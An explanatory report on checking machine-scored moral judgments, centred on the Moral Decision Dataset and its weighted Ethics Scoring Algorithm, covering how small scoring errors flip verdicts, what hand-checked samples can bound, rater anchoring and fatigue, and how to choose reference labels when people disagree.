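# Verifying machine-scored moral cases when only some can be checked by hand

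## How machines score moral cases, and where errors enter

Machine scoring of moral cases means using a computer program, now usually a large language model, to judge whether an act in a described situation was wrong, and often how wrong it was and why. Researchers use it when they want more judgments than people could supply by hand, for example to train or test other AI systems on moral questions.

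Terms vary from paper to paper, so this report defines the ones it uses. A *case* is a short description of a situation and an act that calls for moral judgment. The *scorer* is the model or program that gives the case an *ethical score*, either a number on a scale or a label such as "morally wrong". Much of the literature calls such a scorer an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A *collection* is all the cases that a scorer has scored. A *rater* is a person who judges a case by hand, and researchers compare the machine's score with the rater's judgment, called the *reference label*. The *checked sample* consists of the cases that have both a machine score and a reference label. In a large collection this sample is usually small, and any belief about the remaining scores is an inference from it or from indirect tests.

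### The Moral Decision Dataset

Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, in *Moral Compass* (2025), built one such collection, the Moral Decision Dataset, from posts on 28 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). In each post, someone describes a situation and asks whether they acted rightly or how to resolve a moral problem. Some of the forums deal with legal and professional matters, others with everyday life. The team reviewed the posts by hand and removed forum announcements, updates to earlier posts and rows with missing data, which left 13,576 cases.

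A language model then turned each post into a row of 13 features. Some are short free text, mostly under five words: the action, who did it, who was affected, what followed, and which ethical principles the act upheld or violated. For others, the model had to pick from a fixed list. These include the consequence's severity (mild, moderate or significant), utility (good, bad or neutral) and duration (short-term or long-term), and the intention of the person acting (good, bad or absent). The last feature is a verdict of "morally right", "morally wrong" or "morally grey". Five of the features also received numeric scores from −1 to 1.

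A case in this collection can therefore have two ethical scores, a label that the model writes directly and a number that a formula computes from the feature scores. The team preferred the number for decisions because a person can trace how it was computed. They drew up the list of features with ethicists and applied it to every case, unlike scorers that use criteria experts wrote for each case.

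### From feature scores to a verdict

The formula, which its authors named the Ethics Scoring Algorithm, combines three families of moral theory. Consequentialism judges an act by its outcomes, deontology by duties and rules, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses. Aijaz and colleagues gave each family one measurable stand-in. Consequences stand for consequentialism, the intention of the person acting stands for deontology, and the principles upheld or violated stand for virtue ethics. Each stand-in gets a weight, which the user sets according to the moral philosophy that suits the field. The ethical score of an act is then a weighted sum:

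score = (sign × weight × size) for consequences + the same for principles + the same for intention

Each term's size is the absolute value of its numeric feature score, and its sign comes from the labels. A bad outcome makes the consequence term negative, a violated principle makes the principle term negative, and a good intention makes the intention term positive.

Scores near zero count as morally grey, and the second half of the algorithm decides how near is near enough. It starts from a default threshold for the field in question, taken from a table of 17 fields that ethicists reviewed. Fields with well-documented rules, such as bioethics, have a narrow grey zone, and less regulated ones, such as the ethics of AI, a wider one. To the default the algorithm adds the standard deviation of the three weighted terms, a measure of how far they lie from their own average:

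threshold = default + √[ Σ(term − average term)² ÷ (number of terms − 1) ]

A score below minus the threshold means "morally wrong", a score above plus the threshold "morally right", and anything between is "morally grey".

The authors demonstrate this on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people on one track unless someone pulls a lever and sends it down another, where it will kill one. They treat it as a question of medical ethics, with a default threshold of 0.2, and give consequences a weight of 0.6, principles 0.3 and intention 0.1. For the choice that sacrifices one person, the feature scores are −0.2 for consequences, −0.7 for principles and 1 for intention:

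0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.12 − 0.21 + 0.10 = −0.23

The threshold uses the absolute values of the three terms, 0.12, 0.21 and 0.10. Their average is 0.143 and their standard deviation is 0.0586, which the authors give as 0.0585. Adding 0.0585 to the default gives a threshold of 0.2585. Since −0.23 lies between −0.2585 and 0.2585, the verdict is "grey". The score for sacrificing the five is −0.59, which is below −0.3955, the negative of its threshold, so the verdict is "wrong".

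Without the adjustment, the default of 0.2 would make sacrificing one person count as wrong too. The algorithm also grades each act separately, so killing one remains "grey" even though it scores better than the alternative. Many consequentialists would call it right because the alternative is worse.

### How a small error changes the verdict

Before processing the whole collection, the team compared numeric scores from five language models with scores people had given to a sample of cases. They used the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between machine and human scores, ignoring direction. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an error of 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1. Aijaz and colleagues describe this as relatively low, and for many purposes it is, since it is a tenth of the scale's length.

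An error of that size can change the trolley verdict. If the scorer gives the consequences of sacrificing one person −0.4 instead of −0.2, the score becomes −0.24 − 0.21 + 0.10 = −0.35. The threshold also changes, because the terms are now 0.24, 0.21 and 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.074. The score is farther from zero than the new threshold of about 0.274, so the verdict becomes "wrong".

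The same error has different effects in different places, as a recalculation for each feature shows:

| Feature scores for sacrificing one person | Ethical score | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −0.23 | 0.259 | grey |
| Consequences −0.4 instead of −0.2 | −0.35 | 0.274 | wrong |
| Principles −0.9 instead of −0.7 | −0.29 | 0.293 | grey, barely |
| Intention 0.8 instead of 1 | −0.25 | 0.267 | grey |
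| All three errors together | −0.43 | 0.302 | wrong |

Consequences have the largest weight, so an error in the consequence score affects the result most. Even an error smaller than 0.2 can change the verdict, which flips once the consequence score passes about −0.242. That is a shift of 0.042, roughly a fifth of the best model's average error. The threshold also moves, which offsets some of the shift but never all of it, because with three terms the threshold can move at most 58 percent as far as the term that changed.

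How much this matters for a whole collection depends on how many cases lie near a threshold. In six acts from three versions of the trolley problem, the algorithm rates three wrong, two grey and one right. The four clear verdicts are well away from a threshold. For instance, leaving five people to die when the other track is empty scores −0.75 against a threshold of 0.2173. Both grey verdicts are within 0.03 of "wrong". In the second, a doctor who must choose between a friend and a sworn enemy saves the friend. Principles have the largest weight in that case, 0.5, and changing their score from −0.6 to −0.8 makes the act "wrong" too. Six invented cases can't show how many of the 13,576 real ones lie near a threshold, but the real cases are posts chosen for their moral ambiguity, so one would expect scores close to it.

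The mean absolute error therefore does not show how often verdicts are wrong, so researchers count verdicts to find out. A *violation* is a case whose reference label is "wrong". *Sensitivity* is the share of violations that the scorer marks as violations, and *specificity* is the share of non-violations that it leaves unmarked. Marking the sacrifice of one person as "wrong" when raters regard it as grey lowers specificity, while passing a real violation as grey lowers sensitivity. *Youden's J* is the sum of the two minus one, so a perfect scorer gets 1 and one that does no better than chance gets 0. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two sources of labels agree beyond what chance alone would produce.

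The mean absolute error also doesn't show whether the scores are too harsh or too lenient. With a mean absolute error of 0.2, the scores could be too harsh as often as too lenient, and these errors would partly cancel when someone counts how many acts in the collection were morally wrong. The same figure could also come from errors that are all too harsh, which would not cancel.

### Four places where errors enter

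A wrong verdict can result from errors in the source text, feature extraction, numeric scoring, or the choice of weights and thresholds. Distinguishing these errors is useful because they have different remedies.

Errors can enter first through the source text, and every later step depends on it. The posts in the Moral Decision Dataset are one-sided accounts by people with a stake in the answer. Aijaz and colleagues concede that some posts may be exaggerated or invented and that they cannot confirm any of them. They assume that most are true, citing research on Reddit and the votes that posts and comments receive.

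Some posts may also be machine-written. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd*, looked for machine-generated text in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024, including r/AITAH, where people ask whether they behaved badly. They counted only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) that their detector rated at least 99 percent likely to be machine-generated. They found little such text overall, with peaks of up to 9 percent in some communities in some months. The highest peaks they list for comments were in forums for teenagers and men's fashion, so the finding is only weak evidence about moral dilemmas. Such strict criteria will also have missed some machine-written posts.

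How much an invented post damages a collection depends on how the collection is used. A scorer can still judge a fictional case correctly, because whether the act *as described* was wrong does not depend on whether it happened. Invented posts do much more damage to claims about how people actually treat each other.

In feature extraction, the model labels who did what to whom. Errors here can be larger than errors in the numbers, because the labels set the signs in the weighted sum. For example, the choice to sacrifice five people scores −0.59. If the model mislabels the outcome's utility as "good", the consequence term changes from −0.48 to +0.48 and the total becomes 0.37. The threshold stays at 0.3955 because it doesn't depend on the signs, so a clearly wrong act becomes grey and comes within 0.03 of "right". The tight format can also cause errors, because a post with several consequences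 for several people has to fit into a few words, and anything the model leaves out is not counted in the sum.

The authors chose a model for this step using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how many words a machine's text shares with a reference text. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did best, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.63 and a BLEU score of 0.19. Word overlap is a rough guide for moral cases, because a summary that swaps the liar with the person who heard the lie shares nearly every word with the correct one.

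The five models' mean absolute errors in numeric scoring ranged from 0.2 for the smallest model to 0.336 for DeepSeek-R1, which was built for step-by-step reasoning. Llama, the best at extraction, had an error of 0.312. A model's performance on one task is evidently poor evidence of its performance on the other. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures describe this collection, not the best that a scorer could do now.

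A rater can check each of these steps one case at a time, by comparing the post with its features and the features with their numbers. Whether the post is true is also a question of fact, though usually one the rater can't settle. The weights and thresholds, however, apply to all cases at once and express a view about what counts morally, so rereading a case can't show which settings are correct. For example, someone who thinks intentions are irrelevant could move their weight of 0.1 to consequences. Sacrificing one person would then score −0.35 against a threshold of 0.307, and the verdict would be "wrong" even though no feature score had changed. Setting the default threshold for medical ethics at 0.17 instead of 0.2 would have the same effect.

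Even a detail that looks technical can be a choice of this kind. The published thresholds are calculated from terms with their signs dropped. If the signs were kept, the threshold for sacrificing one person would be about 0.36, and the harsher consequence score of −0.4 would raise it to about 0.39. The score of −0.35 would then stay inside the grey zone, so the flip would disappear.

Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar accept that such settings are open to choice. Their follow-up paper, *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026), applies the same formula to university admissions and bank loans, so they had to decide which facts about an applicant stand for severity, intention and the rest. For example, they let the strength of an applicant's personal statement and research experience stand for intention. They write that another user might map the features differently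 and that this would not be a mistake.

The pairing of features with moral theories has changed from paper to paper. *Moral Compass* and the paper on admissions and loans both tie intention to deontology and principles to virtue ethics. But Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025), in *ApplE*, a formal vocabulary of applied ethics that supplied the features, treat intention as a clue to virtue. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, also put intention under virtue ethics, and they put principles under deontology. Both pairings are philosophically defensible, but the choice between them can change a verdict. In the trolley case, if each theory keeps its weight but the two features swap theories, intention gets a weight of 0.3 and principles 0.1. Sacrificing five people then scores −0.25 against a threshold of 0.406, and the verdict changes from "wrong" to "grey". *Beyond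 Binary Moral Judgment* also argues that a single number or a yes-or-no verdict is too thin for moral reasoning, and instead describes each case by how strongly each of the three theories bears on it.

Users can rerun a collection under several sets of weights to see which verdicts stay the same. This shows how much the verdicts depend on the weights, but users still have to choose the weights themselves.

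### What people checked

Besides comparing numeric scores, Aijaz and colleagues report two checks that use human judgment. In the first, 8 expert ethicists reviewed the summary, extracted features, scores and model-written synthetic variants for each of 32 cases, and rated their agreement with the model from 1 to 5. Aijaz and colleagues report that the experts' opinions aligned "relatively well" with the model's responses, but don't give an average rating. They also found statistically significant effects of the summary, the consequences and the intention on the moral decision in the ratings. This suggests that experts who accepted the model's account of what happened and why also tended to accept its verdict. That is consistent with extraction errors leading to errors in the verdict, but it doesn't measure how many verdicts were right.

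The 32 cases are 0.24 percent of the collection, too few to learn much about errors unless they are fairly common. The ethicists also rated answers that the model had already given, and a person who sees a plausible answer first may accept it even if they would have written something else. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a reference label from a rater who judged the case without seeing the machine's score.

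For the second check, the team collected the top Reddit comments on 1,000 cases, about 7 percent of the collection, and used the forums' tags to work out whether most commenters thought the poster was justified. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) explains the tags used on r/AmItheAsshole, the best-known forum of this type: YTA means the poster was in the wrong, NTA means the poster was not, NAH means nobody was, ESH means everybody was, and INFO means the commenter needs to know more. Aijaz and colleagues found that the comments "aligned greatly" with the model's responses, including where commenters blamed the poster, but they give no rate of agreement. The tags assign blame to people, while the dataset's verdicts concern acts and include "grey", which has no obvious matching tag, so the result depends partly on how the tags are translated into verdicts.

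There are two further reasons for caution about the comments. Commenters work from the same post as the model, so if the poster left out something important, both will miss it and agree. The thread, including its verdicts, may also have been in the model's training data. Other researchers have tried to limit this second problem by using recent posts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* uses 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) introduced a collection of 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, after the training cut-off of the GPT model it tested. (That collection, the Moral Dilemma Dataset, is separate from the Moral Decision Dataset, though both are abbreviated MDD.) Aijaz and colleagues describe no such date restriction, so some of the agreement could come from memory.

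Both checks concern what the language model produced. *Moral Compass* supports the scoring formula's verdicts only with the trolley examples, which show how the formula behaves. It does not compare those verdicts with independent human verdicts.

The authors acknowledge that 8 ethicists and 32 cases may not be enough to generalise to the whole dataset, but write that this was the most practical way to involve people. They cannot confirm that every case is correct, because checking each one by hand would take too long and cost too much. At five minutes a case, reading the whole collection once would take about 1,130 hours, or some 140 hours for each ethicist. Getting a second opinion on every case would double that.

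For *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz and colleagues picked 450 cases by hand, 30 for each of 15 moral theories. Where they could not find enough real cases, they had the language model DeepSeek write more. They also used DeepSeek-V3 to score how strongly each case belongs to consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. Experts had found that DeepSeek's scores came closest to those of human annotators, so the team treated the model's scores as the true values when training a classifier.

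## What a small hand-checked sample can show

Aijaz and colleagues had ethicists review 32 of the 13,576 cases in the Moral Decision Dataset. How much researchers can learn about the other 13,544 from such a check depends on how they pick the cases, how many they pick and how well the raters judge them.

### Random and hand-picked samples

In a simple random sample, every case in the collection is equally likely to be chosen. If the scorer gets 8 percent of all cases wrong, each draw has an 8 percent chance of turning up an error, even if nobody suspects where the errors are. A researcher can therefore use the cases people read to draw conclusions about the ones they didn't. With hand-picked cases, the chance of finding an error also depends on the picker's habits, to an unknown degree.

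Suppose half the posts in a collection are short and clear, and the scorer gets 1 percent of them wrong. The other half are long and tangled, and it gets 15 percent of those wrong. The overall error rate is 8 percent. A random sample of 32 posts will contain no errors about 7 percent of the time. If someone picks 32 short posts instead, perhaps just to save the raters' time, the sample will contain no errors about 72 percent of the time.

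Hand-picking cases has legitimate uses. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts coded 60 chatbot responses to people seeking emotional support. One kind of support was rarer than the others, so the researchers deliberately included responses with low and high machine scores for it. They state that the sample was meant to test agreement across the range of scores, not to estimate how common that kind of support was in the whole collection.

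A random sample also supports claims only about the pool it came from. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether four language models hold back from causal claims that the evidence doesn't support, and had one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, score all 480 responses. Okumura then scored 50 randomly chosen responses without seeing the machine's scores, and the two sets of scores matched on 90 percent. But all 50 were Opus 4.7's own answers to one type of prompt. The experiment had eight combinations of model and prompt type, and Okumura acknowledges that the check doesn't show whether the machine's scores are reliable for the other seven. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) avoided this problem by drawing 100 items at random from all its models and conditions. A human who hadn't seen the machine's labels agreed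 with 97 of them.

### What a clean sample would prove

The best result a check can give is no errors at all, and a short calculation shows what that would be worth. Let *p* be the share of the collection that the scorer gets wrong. One random case is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random cases are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5 percent of the time:

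(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The limit can be approximated as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

For 32 cases the exact limit is 8.9 percent, so even if raters had found no errors in 32 random cases, up to about 1,200 of the 13,576 scores could still be wrong. That is a worst case, not an estimate, but the sample could easily miss a smaller number of errors. If 2 percent of the scores were wrong, or about 270, a random sample of 32 would more likely than not contain none of them. The limit rises quickly once raters find errors, to 14 percent with one error in 32 and 18 percent with two.

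Ruling out smaller error rates takes much larger samples. An error-free sample of 59 cases bounds the error rate below 5 percent, while 299 cases are needed for 1 percent and about 2,995 for 0.1 percent. The formula applies when the sample is a small part of the collection. A sample of 2,995 would be more than a fifth of the Moral Decision Dataset, so roughly 2,600 cases would be enough there.

The ethicists' review doesn't support even the 8.9 percent figure. Aijaz and colleagues call the 32 "unique sample cases" and don't say they drew them at random. They also report agreement ratings, not a count of errors. A 4 out of 5 could mean the score was right but the wording was poor, or the score was slightly off, so the ratings can't be turned into an error rate.

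### Subgroups and rare errors

The overall error rate is the easiest thing to learn from a sample. If raters find 30 errors in 300 random cases, the overall rate is about 10 percent, give or take 3.4 percentage points. But the dataset's cases come from 28 forums, and 300 random cases would include only about 11 from a typical forum. One error in those 11 cases is compatible with a true error rate for that forum anywhere from 0.2 to 41 percent.

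This happens because precision depends mainly on how many cases people check within a group, and very little on the group's size. To set a 5 percent upper limit on the error rate in each of the 28 forums, people would need to check about 59 cases per forum, or 1,652 in total, and find no errors. Each limit could still be wrong up to 5 percent of the time, so one or two of the 28 might well be.

The medical study shows how a low overall error rate can hide a higher one in a subgroup. Its scorer judged whether a model's text acknowledged a misleading cue. The scorer made three errors in 100 items, all on one of the study's two types of cue, and each time it reported an acknowledgement where the human found none. The human had found 14 texts of that type with no acknowledgement, so the scorer got 21 percent of them wrong. With only 14 texts, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about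 5 to 51 percent.

Rare cases cause the same difficulty, because raters need to check actual violations to measure sensitivity. If 5 percent of the cases in a collection were violations, a random sample would need about 1,180 cases to include 59 of them. Serious errors may be rarer still. If the scorer marked serious abuse as "morally right" in one case out of every 1,000, this collection would contain about 14 such errors. A random sample of 32 would have a 3 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 299 would have a 26 percent chance. A researcher could truthfully report an overall error rate below 1 percent while all 14 remained in the data. Sampling some kinds of case more heavily than others reduces the number of hand checks needed to find such errors.

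### What checking costs

The hours needed for hand-checking equal the number of cases, times the raters per case, times the minutes per case, divided by 60. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that most researchers use one to five raters per item. Published timings give a lower bound for the minutes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers without help took 54 seconds each to label conversation excerpts averaging 592 characters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people took 48 to 71 seconds to check one figure against a table. Judging a long post about a family quarrel should take longer, so the table below compares one minute with five.

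| Goal | Cases | Hours: 1 rater, 1 minute | Hours: 3 raters, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a check of 32 cases | 32 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Bound overall errors below 1% | 299 | 5 | 75 |
| Bound errors below 5% in each of 28 forums | 1,652 | 28 | 413 |
| Bound overall errors below 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 | 749 |
| Check every case | 13,576 | 226 | 3,394 |

At an assumed $50 an hour, the slower version of the 299-case check would cost about $3,700, and checking every case would cost about $170,000. If raters find any errors in the samples of 299, 1,652 or 2,995 cases, they will have to check more cases to reach the same limit.

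With the same number of ratings, a team could have three raters check 299 cases or one rater check 897. If the single rater found no errors, that would bound the scorer's error rate at 0.33 percent, but this design relies on a rater who never makes mistakes. If the rater is wrong on 2 percent of cases, about 18 of the 897 will look like machine errors even when the scorer is perfect. Several raters per case can outvote an occasional mistake.

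### Approving a score or giving one

Raters can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong score. The zero-error bound assumes that they notice every error. If they notice only a share *d* of the errors, a clean sample limits *p* × *d* instead of *p*, so the true limit on *p* is the calculated limit divided by *d*.

Beck and colleagues ran a randomized experiment to measure how often people miss errors when a machine's answer is already on the screen. The 2,784 participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but the researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82 percent of slips such as swapped digits, about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, and only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. At that last detection rate (*d* = 0.31), a clean check of 299 cases bounds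 the error rate at 3.2 percent instead of 1 percent, and a clean check of 32 bounds it at 29 percent. Moral cases are a different task, so the 31 percent won't carry over exactly, but most mistakes in a moral score are probably more like misapplied rules than swapped digits.

The design of the form also affected how participants checked the figures. Some had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

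Those figures had right answers, but Schroeder and colleagues studied labels that are open to interpretation, which is closer to moral scoring. They took 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and five people labelled each one with themes from a list. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Across the main experiment and its replications, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations.

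When people worked alone, a majority of the five chose only 40 percent of GPT-4's labels. When they saw the suggestions first, the figure was between 81 and 87 percent. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the labels people gave and adds fewer others. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the people who worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen the suggestions as text.

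Seeing the suggestions also changed what people found in the conversations. People working alone found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those who had seen suggestions found 19. All five raters agreed with 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and with 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted. High agreement among raters who saw the same machine answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

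The experiment can't show which labels were better. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that some people would otherwise have missed. Participants did equally well on test questions with and without suggestions, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But measuring how often people would reach the machine's answer independently requires asking them before they see it.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found a much smaller difference. Two people checked a language model's emotion labels for 40 Polish texts and agreed with the model 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the team hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50 percent longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. Two raters are too few to outweigh the larger experiment, and they had worked with the model's labels before working without them. The time saving is also uncertain. In Schroeder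 and colleagues' study, people with suggestions took longer, 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54, though they spent part of that time answering an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

A team can get both an independent judgment and the benefit of the machine's suggestions by collecting the judgment first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on guessing speakers' attributes from text, shows raters the model's output only after they have recorded their own answer. A second look is worthwhile because, in the project's routine labelling of more than 10,000 items, people's labels were usually right, but they often found only about half of what they should have. This estimate comes from items selected for disagreement, so people probably missed a smaller share across all items. When verifying a scorer, a team should use the first answer as the reference label and record any later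 revision separately.

### Anchoring on moral answers

Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion on later judgment anchoring. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether it affects moral judgments, using two versions of the trolley problem, one in which a person can flip a switch and one in which they must push a stranger off a bridge. Participants first read an argument, written by ChatGPT, for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice shifted judgments in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge version. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

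Most participants didn't notice the effect, since 80 percent said they would have given the same answer without the advice. So a research team can't rule out anchoring by asking its raters whether the machine's score influenced them. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who correctly recalled both the advice and its source, so the effect may be weaker among people who pay less attention. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two later studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, though it barely changed some decisions.

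People appear to be swayed more by a machine's answer when it comes with an explanation. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas. Some heard a bare answer from what they took to be an AI, some heard the answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning, and some heard six other people agree on it. A control group heard no answer. In most dilemmas the answer was one that people would normally reject. The AI with reasons swayed people significantly more than the AI without them, and its influence did not differ significantly from that of the unanimous group, though with about 40 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The result suggests that hiding the score is not enough if the rater can still read the scorer's explanation.

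Aijaz and colleagues also let their ethicists see the model's output, and asked them before and after the review how much confidence they had in its answers. The ethicists' confidence stayed about the same on objective questions but rose on subjective ones. The answers may have been good enough to justify the increase, or the ethicists may have adjusted to them over 32 cases, and a review without blind scoring can't distinguish the two.

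### Distrust of machine answers

Knowing that a score comes from a machine can also make raters too harsh. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) showed 230 people moral judgments with short justifications, some from humans and some from GPT-3.5 models. Participants guessed the source of each judgment and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less often with judgments they believed came from a machine, but in dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, they agreed more often with the models' judgments than with the human ones.

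Participants formed these beliefs themselves, so disliking an answer may have led them to believe that a machine wrote it, rather than the reverse. The researchers suggest something similar. Krügel and colleagues tested cause better by assigning the stated source at random, and they found that the source hardly mattered. Distrust may therefore be a smaller problem than anchoring, although the two experiments asked people to do different things.

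Beck and colleagues found that participants who had expressed negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures, and were more accurate overall. If a team lets people approve machine scores, its measured error rate will depend partly on whom it hires.

Blind scoring should prevent both anchoring and distrust, as long as raters see only the case. Showing them the machine's answer without its name is a weaker measure, because people can often recognise the style. Garcia and colleagues' participants identified the source 64 to 71 percent of the time. Shortening the machine's answers and adding typing errors brought this below 60 percent, which was still better than chance. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and Fernandes (2024) found that people who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral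 reasoning above humans', and could then tell the two apart at better than chance. The researchers suggest that people may have recognised GPT-4's answers by their perceived quality.

### Fatigue and drift

Blind raters can still get worse over a long job. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven main batches over about ten weeks. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The decline isn't visible in the overall figure of 0.76, which would count as excellent by the usual convention.

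Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which can be a sign of inattention. Speed didn't explain the drop in agreement, since the students had sped up well before the sharpest fall. Timing was a better predictor, with a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The longest gaps came in the later batches, around exams and deadlines, so the study can't fully separate the effects of scheduling and fatigue. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from one another.

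Researchers can look for drift in a checker's judgments by including hidden repeats of earlier cases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two people who judged, among other things, whether passages in research papers were annoying. One gave the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats and the other on 67 of 80. The second person's rate of "annoying" labels also rose between two batches done on different days, from 5.6 to 10 percent for one group of papers. Because the passages came in random order, the rise affected all groups of papers alike and distorted comparisons between them less than it distorted the overall rate. A check of moral scores can also use hidden repeats and random order. Hidden repeats matter most when the aim is to estimate an overall error rate, because random order doesn't protect that rate from drift.

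### Checking every case

Some collections are small enough to check in full by hand, without sampling. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 229 one-sentence descriptions of acts to study how language models judge people who have done both good and bad things. Each act is labelled with the area of morality it mainly concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity) and with its intensity, on a five-step scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue. A language model assigned the intensity labels.

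Three people labelled all 229 acts on both questions without seeing the existing labels or any model's output. Their majority choice matched the original moral area for 198 acts, or 86.5 percent. Their median rating exactly matched the machine's intensity label for 207 acts, or 90.4 percent, and was within one step of it for all but one act. The raters also agreed closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.895 for the moral area and 0.948 for intensity.

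The 22 intensity mismatches are a complete count, so they have no sampling error. A random sample of 32 acts would have contained about three mismatches, which is compatible with an error rate anywhere from roughly 2 to 25 percent. Because Zhang and colleagues knew which labels were in dispute, they could also test whether those labels affected their results. They reran their main analysis once with the human intensity labels and once without the profiles built on disputed acts, and the main finding held for all ten models both times.

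At one minute per label, this check would have taken about 23 hours. The same procedure would take more than 1,350 hours for the 13,576 cases in the Moral Decision Dataset, even if raters could judge a whole Reddit post as quickly as a single sentence.

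## What counts as a correct score when people disagree

An error rate is only as meaningful as the reference labels used to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues checked all 229 of their one-sentence acts, and their three raters mostly agreed, so the labels were easy to choose. People disagree more about longer cases, so researchers have to decide whose answer the scorer should match.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* describes a person whose brother has got into graduate school and asked for help paying for it. The person can afford to help but has two children, and asks whether it is okay to refuse. Suppose six of ten raters call the refusal wrong and four do not.

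### Four kinds of reference label

The most common choice is the majority's answer, which here is "wrong". A scorer that also answers "wrong" agrees with most of these ten raters, but not necessarily with most people. If the ten are a random sample from a larger population, a 6–4 split is compatible with anywhere from 26 to 88 percent of that population condemning the refusal. Even if the true figure is exactly 60 percent, a new panel of ten would reach the opposite verdict 17 percent of the time and tie 20 percent of the time, and a panel of three would reach the opposite verdict 35 percent of the time. An apparent machine error on such a case may therefore only reflect which raters were available. The majority label also doesn't show how divided the raters were, since a 6–4 vote and a 10–0 vote both become "wrong".

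A team could ask an expert instead. This helps when a question requires training, such as whether an act breaks a duty in Kant's sense, and an expert may also read more carefully than a hurried crowdworker. But experts hold competing theories. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) uses the bridge version of the trolley problem as an example. A utilitarian would push the stranger to save five people, while a Kantian would refuse to use a person as a means. Two experts could therefore give this case opposite labels without either making a mistake. Matching one expert's label shows agreement with that expert, and perhaps with others who share the same theory.

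The third option is to keep the whole distribution, 60 percent "wrong" and 40 percent "not wrong". A scorer matches it by giving the two answers in those proportions over many runs, or by reporting them as probabilities. A match shows that the scorer can predict how a population divides, but it doesn't show which side is right, so a user who needs one verdict on the brother's tuition still doesn't have one. Some of the split may also come from raters who misread the case.

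A stated rule can settle the case without a vote. The refusal is not wrong under the rule "nobody has to pay for another adult's education", but it may well be wrong under the rule "help close family if your children won't suffer for it", though we can't tell from the short description what the children would lose. When a score matches the rule's answer, we know that the score follows from the rule and the facts, but not that the rule is right. The Ethics Scoring Algorithm is a rule of this type, and changing its weights makes it a different rule.

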